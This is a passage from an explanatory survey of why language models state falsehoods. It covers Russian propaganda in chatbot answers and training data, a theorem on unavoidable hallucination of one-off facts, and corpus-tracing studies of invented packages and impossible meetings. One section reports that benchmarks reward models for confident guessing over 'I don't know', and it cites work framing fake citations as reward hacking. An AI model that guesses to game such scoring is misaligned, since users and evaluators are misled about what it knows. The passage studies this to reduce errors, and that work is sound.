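In ISD's test, the results varied greatly with the wording of the question. Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted ones, and 24% of answers to prompts that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. A user who asks for sources on Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks directs the search to a subject that reliable outlets are unlikely to have covered. ISD counted citations, not false statements, so its 18% can't be compared with NewsGuard's 33% as an error rate.

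None of these audits measured how often ordinary users meet such material, but web traffic is partial evidence. The 24tv.ua article *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports at least 300,000 visits from AI tools to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin Russian outlets in the last quarter of 2025. More than 88,000 of these were from ChatGPT to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, a tiny number compared with the hundreds of millions of views RT got from other sources.

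### Has the propaganda reached the weights?

The audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so their results mostly reflect what the chatbots retrieved. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, examined training data instead. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

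DFRLab then tested for memorised text much as the QUT researchers had. It gave the opening sentences of articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a version of Meta's model that only continues text. The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

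Most Pravda articles appeared after the model's cutoff, so this test can't show whether newer models have memorised them. Like the microscopy test, it also can't show what the model would tell a user who asks about the subject. DFRLab nevertheless expects that the articles "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects important to Russian foreign policy. "Almost certainly" is too strong, given DFRLab's own result for Reliable Russian News.

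### Delete, publish or decline

Deleting a false page works best when the page has few copies and the error comes from retrieval. Preprints.org withdrew the second bixonimania paper on 10 April 2026. The withdrawal notice keeps the title but describes the content as fabricated, so a chatbot that finds the page now gets a warning instead of the supposed clinical trial. Developers can block the Pravda network's sites from search results, but its operators keep adding new ones and other sites carry the same stories. ISD recommends a shared list of state-attributed sources, which would cover more of the copies.

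Blocking a site does not remove a claim that is already in a model's weights. DFRLab says only full retraining can do that, although further training at least partly repaired the models that had learned false capitals.

Publishing a true page addresses one of the two causes, the missing data. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with news organisations to fill data voids before bad sources do. A true page is useful however many copies of the falsehood exist, and it can correct retrieved answers as soon as search engines index it. For predictable subjects, such as rumours before an election, this seems the best remedy. But nobody can publish a denial of every pilot or disease that someone might invent, so the correction usually comes after the lie, and until then the false pages are the only ones on the subject.

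A chatbot can also decline to answer, even if nobody has yet spotted the falsehood. In ISD's test, Gemini was the only chatbot that sometimes refused slanted questions, and it cited the fewest Russian state sources. But a flat refusal doesn't help people who ask about a rumour to find out whether it is true. Telling them how thin the evidence is would be more useful. Alyukov and colleagues propose something similar, in which search engines would pass their warnings about data voids on to chatbots. A chatbot asked about bixonimania in May 2024 could have replied that it had found only some blog posts and two unreviewed papers with the same lead author. However, a real but very rare disease may have no more pages than that, and a patient who has it would get the same doubtful reply.

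## Birthdays: errors from a corpus with no false statement in it

Chatbots described bixonimania as real because someone had written false pages about it. But a model can also produce falsehoods when every sentence in its training text is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves this under idealised conditions for base models, which have had pretraining but no later training. On certain kinds of facts, such a model must make errors at a rate that depends on how many of those facts appear exactly once in its training text.

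In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to cover questions and "I don't know" answers, and argued that later training rewards guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature* and adds experiments.

### Facts that follow no pattern

The proofs apply only to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Someone who has never come across this fact cannot tell whether it is true. By contrast, a model can learn the rule behind 572 < 120,523 and apply it to numbers absent from its training text, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such comparisons wrong.

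Birthdays are arbitrary in this sense. In the 2025 version of the proof, each person's birthday is drawn at random from 365 equally likely dates, independently of everyone else's. Every birthday question in the training text is followed by either the right date or "I don't know", and each date is written in only one way. These conditions mostly make the task easier than it is in reality, since false dates in the corpus, for example, would normally add errors.

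A program could avoid errors by always replying "I don't know" or by only copying sentences from such a corpus. But either program would be bad at predicting new text, which is the task in pretraining, because new text keeps mentioning people the corpus does not cover and often gives their birthdays.

### Using singletons to estimate what is missing

How often that happens depends on facts that are not in the corpus, so nobody can count them directly. But there is a way to estimate it from the facts that are. Suppose a corpus contains ten birthday statements. Four give Albert Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three are about people who appear only once. Those three people are singletons, and the singleton rate is

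$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{|S|}{N} = \frac{3}{10}$$

where $S$ is the set of people whose birthday the corpus gives exactly once, and $N$ is the total number of statements.

For each of the seven statements about Einstein and Curie, at least one of the other nine statements mentions the same person. For the remaining three, none does. Since 30% of the statements are about someone who appears nowhere else in the corpus, 30% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new.

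This is the Good-Turing estimate, which builds on an idea of Alan Turing's that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It is very rough with ten statements but improves quickly as the number grows. If a corpus holds 100 million independent statements, the estimate is within about 0.06 percentage points of the true figure with 99% probability, according to the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use.

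The unavoidable errors in the proof are about people whose birthdays never appear in the corpus. The proof uses the singletons only to estimate how many birthdays are missing.

### Why the model has to guess

If a birthday is missing from the corpus, it has no effect on training. The proof therefore treats the date as if it were drawn at random after training has finished. Any date the model gives has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and a better algorithm or a larger network cannot improve those odds.

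This doesn't yet explain why the model gives a date at all instead of saying "I don't know". To show that it must, Kalai and colleagues introduce a second task, called Is-It-Valid, in which a program has to sort statements into true and false. Half of the test statements are true ones from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the sorting program. If it gives a date a probability above 1/364, the date counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. (There are 364 wrong dates for each person.)

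For a person the corpus does not cover, this rule does no better on average than a coin toss. If 20% of the test statements are about such people, the model will missort about 10% of the test. The next step is to show that each sorting mistake leads to wrong answers when the model writes text.

Some mistakes are false dates to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. On average, the model writes each of these more than once in every 364 answers about that person, so they lead directly to errors. The other mistakes are true dates to which the model gives a probability of 1/364 or less, and for these the proof assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was a 30% chance of rain. The proof needs only a weak version of this, in which the model writes answers to which it gives a low probability about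 as often as they appear in real text. Real text will sometimes contain such answers, so the model must sometimes write them too. But only one date is right for each person, so nearly all the improbable dates the model writes will be false.

Together, the two kinds of mistake give

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{missorting rate} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

where $V_c$ is the set of valid answers to question $c$, $E_c$ is the set of wrong ones, and $\delta$ is the model's miscalibration, meaning the gap between how often improbable answers occur in its own writing and in real text. Missorting 10% of the test thus implies an error rate of roughly 20%.

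Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because if $\delta$ were not zero, raising or lowering all the probabilities above 1/364 by the same factor would reduce the loss. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this. The base model was well calibrated, and it became less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

"Calibrated" here means that a model's output matches the patterns of real text, not that the model is honest about uncertainty. A model that output "I don't know" for every person missing from its corpus would be honest but miscalibrated, because real text often gives those people's birthdays. This is why the *Nature* paper concludes that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated.

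### The theorem with numbers

For arbitrary facts, the 2025 theorem states that any training method produces a model for which, with at least 99% probability,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The error rate, err, is the share of the model's answers that are false when questions about each person are as frequent as in the source of the training text. The first correction allows for the two valid answers to each question, the right date and "I don't know". The second allows for chance in which statements the corpus contains, and the third is miscalibration.

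Suppose the corpus contains 100 million birthday statements and 20 million of them are about people who appear only once, so that sr = 0.20. The first correction is 2/364, or about 0.0055. The second is (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000, or about 0.0146. For a perfectly calibrated model,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 - 0 \approx 0.180$$

So at least 18% of its answers would be false, although the corpus contains no false statement. The size of the corpus makes a great difference to this result, even when the singleton rate stays at 20%:

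| Birthday statements | Correction for chance | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none (the formula gives −0.71) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.0146 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.0017 | 19.3% |

For a corpus of fewer than about 330,000 statements, the formula gives a negative number. An error rate can't be negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any errors for a corpus that small, though a model trained on it might still make many.

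Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the minimum. It memorises every birthday in the corpus, including all 20 million singletons. For everyone else, it outputs "I don't know" at the rate found in real text and otherwise picks a date at random. With 100 million statements, at most about 20.1% of its answers would be false, so no proof could raise the minimum much above 18% under these conditions.

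### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether error rates follow the singleton rate in practice. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data came from 10,000 film records in the IMDb database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. To vary the singleton rate, they copied each record a random number of times and drew the training set from the copies. The numbers of copies followed a Pareto distribution, in which a few records can get very many copies while most get few. By changing the distribution's shape, they could produce training sets that ranged from many repeats to almost all singletons.

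As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows errors to rise more slowly than singletons because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. But a bigram model makes errors by joining parts of different true records, which is closer to interference than to guessing a missing birthday. The experiment therefore supports the predicted trend better than it supports the mechanism in the proof.

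Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned (trained further) four language models from the older T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower rates again led to fewer false statements. This isn't a direct test of pretraining either, since learning new facts in fine-tuning can itself cause errors.

In another experiment, the researchers repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training. In the smaller T5 model, at a singleton rate of about 28%, this cut false statements by roughly 40%. In the two GPT-2 models, repeating biographies at the end of training increased false statements, while repeating them at the start reduced false statements by 8–10%. Today's chatbots mostly share GPT-2's basic design, so the smaller reduction is probably more relevant to them.

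The repetition did not add any missing facts. Miao and Kearns think it worked by worsening the models' calibration, making them overconfident about the repeated biographies so that they wrote about those more often and about facts they barely knew less often. This reduces errors when a model is free to choose its subject, which it isn't when a user asks for Kalai's birthday. When the researchers asked the smaller T5 model directly about facts in the biographies, its accuracy stayed roughly the same after the repetition, while ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly.

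### How much does the theorem explain?

Even a corpus that covers much of the web may contain many facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala give two reasons, which are that developers deliberately remove duplicates and that in many kinds of data the share of items appearing once stays about the same as the collection grows. Obituaries and the minutes of public meetings are full of details that nobody repeats elsewhere. This is plausible, but none of these papers measures the singleton rate of a real pretraining corpus, so the 20% is only an illustration.

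Invented references are harder to explain with the theorem. Chatbots are notorious for citing articles that don't exist, yet a real article usually appears many times, on its authors' web pages, in indexes and in other articles. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, which gives little reason to expect errors. According to the *Nature* paper, the theorem sets only a minimum, and neural networks may store such facts less reliably than a database would. That is a fair defence, but it means that an unexpectedly high error rate can never count against the theorem. Some other cause must account for most of the errors in references.

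Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to the original proof's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In science, existing knowledge makes some new claims much more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that training sets with more singletons led to more correct discoveries. A high singleton rate can therefore be useful where facts follow partial patterns. Kalai and Vempala had already restricted their result to facts without such patterns. The objection doesn't apply to birthdays, because Kalai's birthday can't be inferred from other people's.

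The theorem's idealised conditions could also make its minimum for errors too high. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that some feature of real text, such as having several facts in one document, might reduce errors below that minimum.

### Why later training leaves the guesses in place

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, although some readers have concluded the opposite from results like these. A program could answer questions using a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior, so the theorem can't explain why a finished chatbot such as DeepSeek-V3 gives a date without any basis for it.

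Their explanation is diffuse statistical pressure from tests on which a guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Whether such tests are a major reason real models guess is an empirical question. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades answers on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

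The *Nature* paper shows how this affects a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy despite making nearly four times as many errors. But when the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored higher, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%.

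Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for errors in each question. Suppose the test should reward an answer only when the model is more than $t$ confident of it. The penalty for a wrong answer should then be $t/(1-t)$ points, with zero for "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points.

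They tried this on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, together with a simple method to reduce errors. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. On ordinary SimpleQA, this lowered the accuracy of all four models, and GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%. When the question stated a one-point penalty, the same method raised all four scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

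So ordinary accuracy scores can discourage developers from adopting a method that reduces errors. The experiment is weaker evidence that the models learned to guess because of these scores, since the researchers didn't train any models under different grading rules. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes but don't separate the two empirically.

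Benchmarks may not be the only source of the pressure. Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Changing the benchmarks would not remove that incentive. The *Nature* paper also concedes that ordinary tests are closer to real use in one respect, since users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers.

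### Removing, adding and regrading

Removing one document would not prevent the birthday error. Deleting an obituary that gives someone's only recorded birthday would add another person whose birthday the model has to guess. Swapping any one statement for another changes the singleton rate by at most $2/N$, which is 2 in 100 million in the example. A search for the most influential document might still return, for example, a page that made the model slightly more likely to say 3 July, but without that page the model would probably have given another wrong date.

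A developer could lower the singleton rate by deleting every document about rarely mentioned people. The model might then bring up obscure people less often, but it still wouldn't know Kalai's birthday.

Adding the missing fact can prevent the error. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday or the capitals of countries wrong, because their training text repeats these facts many times. A single mention is enough in the idealised proof, where the best model memorises everything, but Ai2's experiments with inserted facts suggest that real models need more than one. Adding facts also prevents errors only on the questions that someone thought to cover.

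Adding more "I don't know" statements to the pretraining text wouldn't solve the problem. The theorem already allows for a corpus with many of them. A calibrated base model learns to say "I don't know" as often as the phrase appears in the text, rather than whenever the answer is missing from its corpus.

Training that rewards abstention could teach a pretrained model to say "I don't know", and stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question already has some effect without new training. In the *Nature* experiment, the four models abstained more in all but one case as the stated threshold rose, but they still guessed too often. With penalties of three and nine points and no consistency check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better answering "I don't know" to every question.

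## Invented packages, senators' colleges and impossible meetings: searching the corpus for the error

The birthday theorem concerns a corpus with no falsehoods. Real corpora contain many, so an obvious way to investigate a model's false statement is to search the training text for it. In HALoGEN, Ravichander and colleagues did this for several kinds of error. They gave 14 models 10,923 prompts across nine tasks, split the answers into separate claims, and checked each claim automatically, for example against an index of software packages. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their error rates, such as 86% false claims for GPT-4 on one task, are out of date. The corpus searches are still useful because they show how far matching documents can explain the errors.

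### Three types of error, with different tests

HALoGEN classifies an error as Type A if the pretraining data contain the correct fact, Type B if they contain an incorrect or out-of-context one, and Type C if they contain neither. An error can be both A and B. For instance, a corpus might include news articles that correctly give Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii and conspiracy websites that give it as Kenya.

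The paper's abstract links these types to likely causes: faulty recollection for A, false knowledge in the data for B and fabrication for C. But the tests only establish what the corpus contains, and they differ from task to task:

| Error | Correct fact present (A) | False or out-of-context fact present (B) | Neither present (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented package | No test | The package's name appears | The name does not appear |
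| Senator's college | A Wikipedia article gives the real college | The senator and the wrong college appear together, and a sample of ten documents supports the false claim | The senator's name never appears with either college |
| Impossible meeting | Both people's names appear with their birth and death dates | Both names appear in one document | The dates are missing for at least one person |

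A type B result therefore means much less for a meeting than for a senator. Two names can share a document for many reasons, whereas the senator test requires text that supports the false claim. The three types also don't cover every error, such as one where a senator's name appears beside the wrong college in documents that don't imply attendance, and the corpus has no Wikipedia article with the right college.

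### Package names that were true somewhere else

Python programs use ready-made code by importing packages. Ravichander and colleagues asked the models to solve 1,085 how-to questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and extracted every name that the resulting programs imported. They looked for each name in PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, and then in Python's own list of modules. If it was in neither, they counted it as invented. They then searched a corpus for the invented names:

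| Model | Corpus searched | Invented names found |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

The researchers read matching documents for five names per model and found that most of the matches were not bad training text, although such text had at first seemed to cause up to 72% of these errors. Some names referred to a file elsewhere in the same project. Others belonged to a discontinued package, to a class or function inside another package, or to a program in a different language. Some packages existed but were listed in the index under a different name.

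Two of the Llama models produced the name "my_class", which shows how true text can mislead. A tutorial can correctly import "my_class" if another file in the same project defines it. The import fails only when a model copies it into a program without that file. Deleting the tutorial would remove useful code and probably wouldn't prevent the error, because many other programs use the same name and a model could easily form it from ordinary naming habits.

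Some of the "invented" names were not errors. The paper lists five examples for GPT-4: "googlesearch", "geometry_msgs", "old_module", "win32com" and "moveit_msgs". A program can import "win32com" once the user installs the PyPI package "pywin32", and "googlesearch" also comes from a package with a slightly different name. The two names ending in "msgs" belong to ROS, a collection of robotics software that people mostly install from outside PyPI. Only "old_module" looks nonexistent, and it is probably a placeholder for the user's own file.

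This could also explain why the match rate rises with model size in both Llama families. If larger models make up fewer names, a greater share of the names that fail the PyPI check will be real, and real names are likely to appear in a corpus. The samples are too small to confirm this. Llama-3-70B imported supposedly invented packages 100 times, but used only 29 different names.

A match is better evidence when the name is unusual. GPT-3.5 produced "ibm_power_ibmi_v1", which a model would be unlikely to produce by chance. HALoGEN counts such a name the same as "my_class" in its percentages and gives no baseline for accidental matches. Searching Dolma for names that other models invented could provide one. If about 38% of those names also appeared there, OLMo's match rate would be no evidence that it had learned its inventions from Dolma.

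### Senators' colleges

Another task asked whether any US senator had ever represented a given state and attended a given college. The correct answer to all 500 questions was no. Asked about Kentucky and the University of Pennsylvania, the model Mixtral answered yes and named John Breckinridge. For six models, the researchers took the senators named in false answers and searched for the colleges they had really attended. For the Llama models, they commonly found this information in C4.

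Ai2's experiment with inserted facts suggests that one Wikipedia article may be too little for a model to learn a fact from, so the model may never have learned this one, even though the error looks like a failure to recall it. The question also requires more than the fact the researchers searched for. To answer no, a model has to know where every senator from that state went to college, and hardly any page would state that none of them went to a particular one.

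The prompt made things worse by telling the model to reply yes or no before naming anyone. A model that wrongly began with "yes" then had to name a senator. It might have been able to state correctly where Breckinridge studied and still have named him. Asking the model directly about Breckinridge's education would help separate the two explanations. If it answered correctly, adding more pages about Breckinridge to the corpus would be unlikely to help.

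### Meetings that could not have happened

For the third search, the researchers paired famous people whose lives did not overlap and asked for an account of their "famous meeting". The model Falcon 40B wrote that the comedian Joan Rivers and Irene Stefani had worked together on *The Tonight Show* and written a play, *Fun City*. Stefani was an Italian missionary nun who died in 1930, three years before Rivers was born.

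The researchers took 100 such answers from each of three models and found that the two names rarely shared a document. This negative result is fairly convincing because the test was lenient. Even a long list of famous people would have counted as a match if it included both names.

True documents could still have supplied parts of the story. Rivers did co-write a play called *Fun City*, but with other people. A search for documents that mention both women would miss every review of that play.

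The larger cause is probably the question, which presupposes that the meeting took place. Of 1,500 questions, Llama-2-7B answered 4 as if the meeting had happened, Llama-2-13B answered 410 that way and Llama-2-70B answered 1. Meta pretrained all three on the same mix of data, so the corpus can't explain the difference. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that investment in post-training may be why the Llama and GPT models so often declined questions they should have declined. If so, changing how a model learns to respond to a false premise would prevent more of these errors than adding or removing documents.

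### Summaries that misread the text supplied

When a model summarises an article, the facts it needs are in the prompt. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 false statements from the summaries of the better-performing models and found that 83 misrepresented the article. The other 17 added something from outside the article, and 11 of those came from OLMo 7B.

In one of the paper's examples, a news story describes a fire on an oil platform and says the company had not disclosed the cause. Mixtral's summary stated that the cause was unknown. Searching a training corpus for that sentence would be pointless, because the model was given the correct information and changed its meaning.

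Added facts are better candidates for a corpus search, so the researchers checked 50 more of OLMo's errors. In 46% of them, the model had added outside information, often a date or time. For each added fact that they could look up, the researchers read ten relevant pretraining documents, and they found no support for any of these facts. Ten documents per fact is a small sample of a huge corpus, but the search found no evidence that false documents caused these errors.

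In a related task, models rewrote text in simpler language. About 65% of the checkable false terms appeared somewhere in the pretraining data. This explains almost nothing about the errors, because a term can appear in many documents unrelated to the error.

### What a match or a missing match can establish

Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that their searches do not establish cause and leave that to future work. A model can train on a text without picking up the behaviour people expect the text to produce. In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of how models report on themselves, researchers predicted that transcripts of AI assistants in OLMo 2's training data would produce a certain behaviour in the base model, but they saw no change in that behaviour over four trillion tokens of training.

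Finding no match in the corpus is also weak evidence. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word after seeing the first 25 tokens. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still finish about 40% of the passages. Near-copies and shorter fragments remained in the data, and some passages followed patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. When the researchers also deleted text that only partly matched, models could finish about 1% of the passages.

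*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on OLMo-2-1B and found that many memorised passages are software licences and other boilerplate. Such text exists in many slightly different versions, so the 40% figure may not apply to an ordinary false claim. But a search for exact wording can still miss related training text, as it would have with the bushfire posts.

In HALoGEN, a missing match may also mean that the researchers searched the wrong corpus. Of the eight package figures, only the 38% for OLMo comes from a search of the model's own training corpus, because the other models' training data wasn't public. For the Llama models, the researchers searched C4, which Meta had named as a source for the first Llama but not for the later ones. For the GPT models, they searched OpenWebText, an open recreation of the web pages used to train GPT-2. Meta may have filtered out the page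 where a name appears in C4, and OpenAI may well have trained on undisclosed program code containing names that are missing from OpenWebText.

### OLMoTrace and looser searches

OLMoTrace doesn't need a stand-in corpus for the models it covers, because it searches all their training data, including the post-training data that HALoGEN left out. Its index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Finding a phrase is therefore like looking up a word in a dictionary, and takes about 40 steps in each of the index's 12 parts.

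For each point in a model's answer, the program finds the longest run of words that appears verbatim in the training data. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones and scores the rest by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens:

$$P(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i)$$

Here $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the tokens in run $s$, and $p(w_i)$ is token $w_i$'s share of the training data. Two tokens that each make up 1% of the data give a score of 1 in 10,000, while two that each make up 0.001% give 1 in 10 billion. Long runs and runs with unusual words therefore get low scores. The program keeps the lowest-scoring runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping runs and ranks the documents by how closely their words match the whole question and answer. This takes about four and a half seconds for a typical answer.

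The matching documents are often about something else. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, who built the tool, used an AI judge to rate the top five documents for each of 98 conversations, and it rated 55% of the documents as on topic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the tool as enabling the "attribution of memorised content", but a list of matching phrases isn't enough for that. The highlighted phrases in a false account of a meeting, for example, could all come from true biographies.

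The tool's main advantage over a percentage is that users can read the document around the match. Someone checking an odd package name could see that it refers to a local file. But the tool might never display a name made of common words, such as "my_class", because it favours unusual ones. It also works less well on altered code. In preliminary tests for *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in a program broke the match into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

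Other tools accept changes in wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes one that allows similar, extra or missing words and searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. It builds the phrase one word at a time, trying similar words and dropping any combination that never occurs in the corpus. The tool found test questions in training data that exact searches had missed. However, it gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of about 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. A loose enough search for a false claim about a gold medal could therefore return a true claim about a bronze medal.

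A search by overall meaning can find a passage that has been completely reworded. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) used this kind of search to look for reworded test questions in Olmo 3's data, but it covered only a random 1% of the pretraining text, along with all the post-training data. A 1% sample is reasonable for estimating how common such questions are, but not for finding the document that caused an error, because it has only a 1 in 100 chance of including any particular page. A claim would need to be on 69 pages for an even chance of finding at least one.

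### Counting across the whole corpus

Some researchers count words or names across the corpus instead of looking for a matching document. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether such counts could predict errors by two models whose training corpus, of 1.3 trillion tokens, is public. Common phrases in a question were only a weak sign that the answer would be right. Very common answers were often wrong, perhaps because the models fell back on stock phrases. Adding the counts to the model's own confidence raised the accuracy of one error detector from 77.6% to 78.1% on the trivia test TriviaQA. The gains were larger on another test, but the results there varied a lot between runs.

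Counting pairs of names works better, though it has the same weakness as HALoGEN's meeting test. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the two names in a claim ever appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in OLMo 2's pretraining data. If they don't, the system retrieves documents and rewrites the sentence. In one example, OLMo 2 wrote that the mother of the Polish film director Xawery Żuławski was Anna Żuławski. The two names never appeared together, so the system looked up his mother and found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

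To see what the check missed, the researchers took 200 wrong answers from each of two question sets and had an AI model mark the false sentences. The check caught 95 of 183 in one set and 95 of 202 in the other, or about half. In 59% to 68% of the missed sentences, the two names appeared together in the corpus, but the sentence got the relation between them wrong. Searching for the whole claim as a phrase raised detection to 77% to 81%. But this analysis included only wrong answers, so it can't show how often the stricter search would flag a true sentence whose exact wording is missing from the corpus.

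Different names for the same thing cause false alarms too, since a search for "New York City" misses "NYC". *LMEnt* (2025) reduces this problem with a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens in which software has linked about 400 million mentions, including pronouns, to the people, places and things they refer to. The corpus is less than a thousandth the size of OLMo 2's, so it is better for controlled experiments than for tracing a large model's errors.

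Counts also lose less reliability than document searches when researchers have to use a stand-in corpus. Large web corpora overlap enough that a name rare in one is probably rare in another. Min and colleagues used OLMo 2's data to guide retrieval for GPT-5-chat, whose training data are secret, and raised its score on one question set to 59.7%, compared with 51.0% for the best alternative they tested. Counts from a stand-in corpus can help predict where a model will make mistakes, but they can't establish that OpenAI trained GPT-5-chat on any particular page.

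Researchers with access to a model's training corpus can compare its predictions with counts from that text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) did this for the verb tenses, such as "was" or "will be", that OLMo 2 models choose after a given year. The models' predictions were closer to predictions from simple counts of their training text than to random baselines. A tendency like this can come from millions of ordinary sentences, none of which a search could identify as the source.

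## A request for one paper answered with another: interference among true facts

A tendency that a model learns from many ordinary sentences can also lead it to a false answer. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the address of paper 1410.3916 on arXiv, a website where scientists post their work, and asked for a short summary. That paper is *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014), about models with a long-term memory. GPT-4o instead described *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014), which introduced a very popular method for adjusting a model's weights during training.

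Both papers exist, and this error can happen even if no web page has confused them. The first four digits of an arXiv number give the year and month, so 1410 means October 2014. Adam's number is 1412.6980. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "1410" into "141" and "0", and probably splits "1412" into "141" and "2". If so, the two papers' addresses have the same tokens up to and including "141", as do those of all arXiv papers from the last three months of 2014.

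### Finding the trigger in the prompt

Sun and colleagues looked for the parts of the prompt that led to "Adam". Their method picked out ten fragments, all but one from the address, including "xiv", "/pdf", "141" and "0". They then kept the fragments and changed nearly everything else. One prompt surrounded them with random text in several languages, and another with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon. GPT-4o named Adam in all four published examples, although most of the digits after "1410" had changed too. They note that other famous papers could appear instead, so the fragments may point to well-known machine learning papers of that period more than to Adam itself.

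The method looks for *subsequences*, which are tokens taken from the prompt in their original order but not necessarily from next to each other. It scores how strongly each subsequence $s$ is associated with the false output $o$:

$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \mid s)}{P(o)}$$

$P(o)$ is the share of all answers that contain the false output, and $P(o \mid s)$ is its share among answers to prompts that contain $s$. Suppose a model answers 1,000 varied prompts and mentions Adam in 20 answers, or 2%. Fifty of the prompts contain the address fragments, and 15 of those 50 answers mention Adam, or 30%. The fragments' score is $\ln(0.30/0.02) = \ln 15 \approx 2.71$. If "summarize" appears in 200 prompts and 6 of the answers to them mention Adam, or 3%, its score is only $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. A score of zero means the fragment makes no difference.

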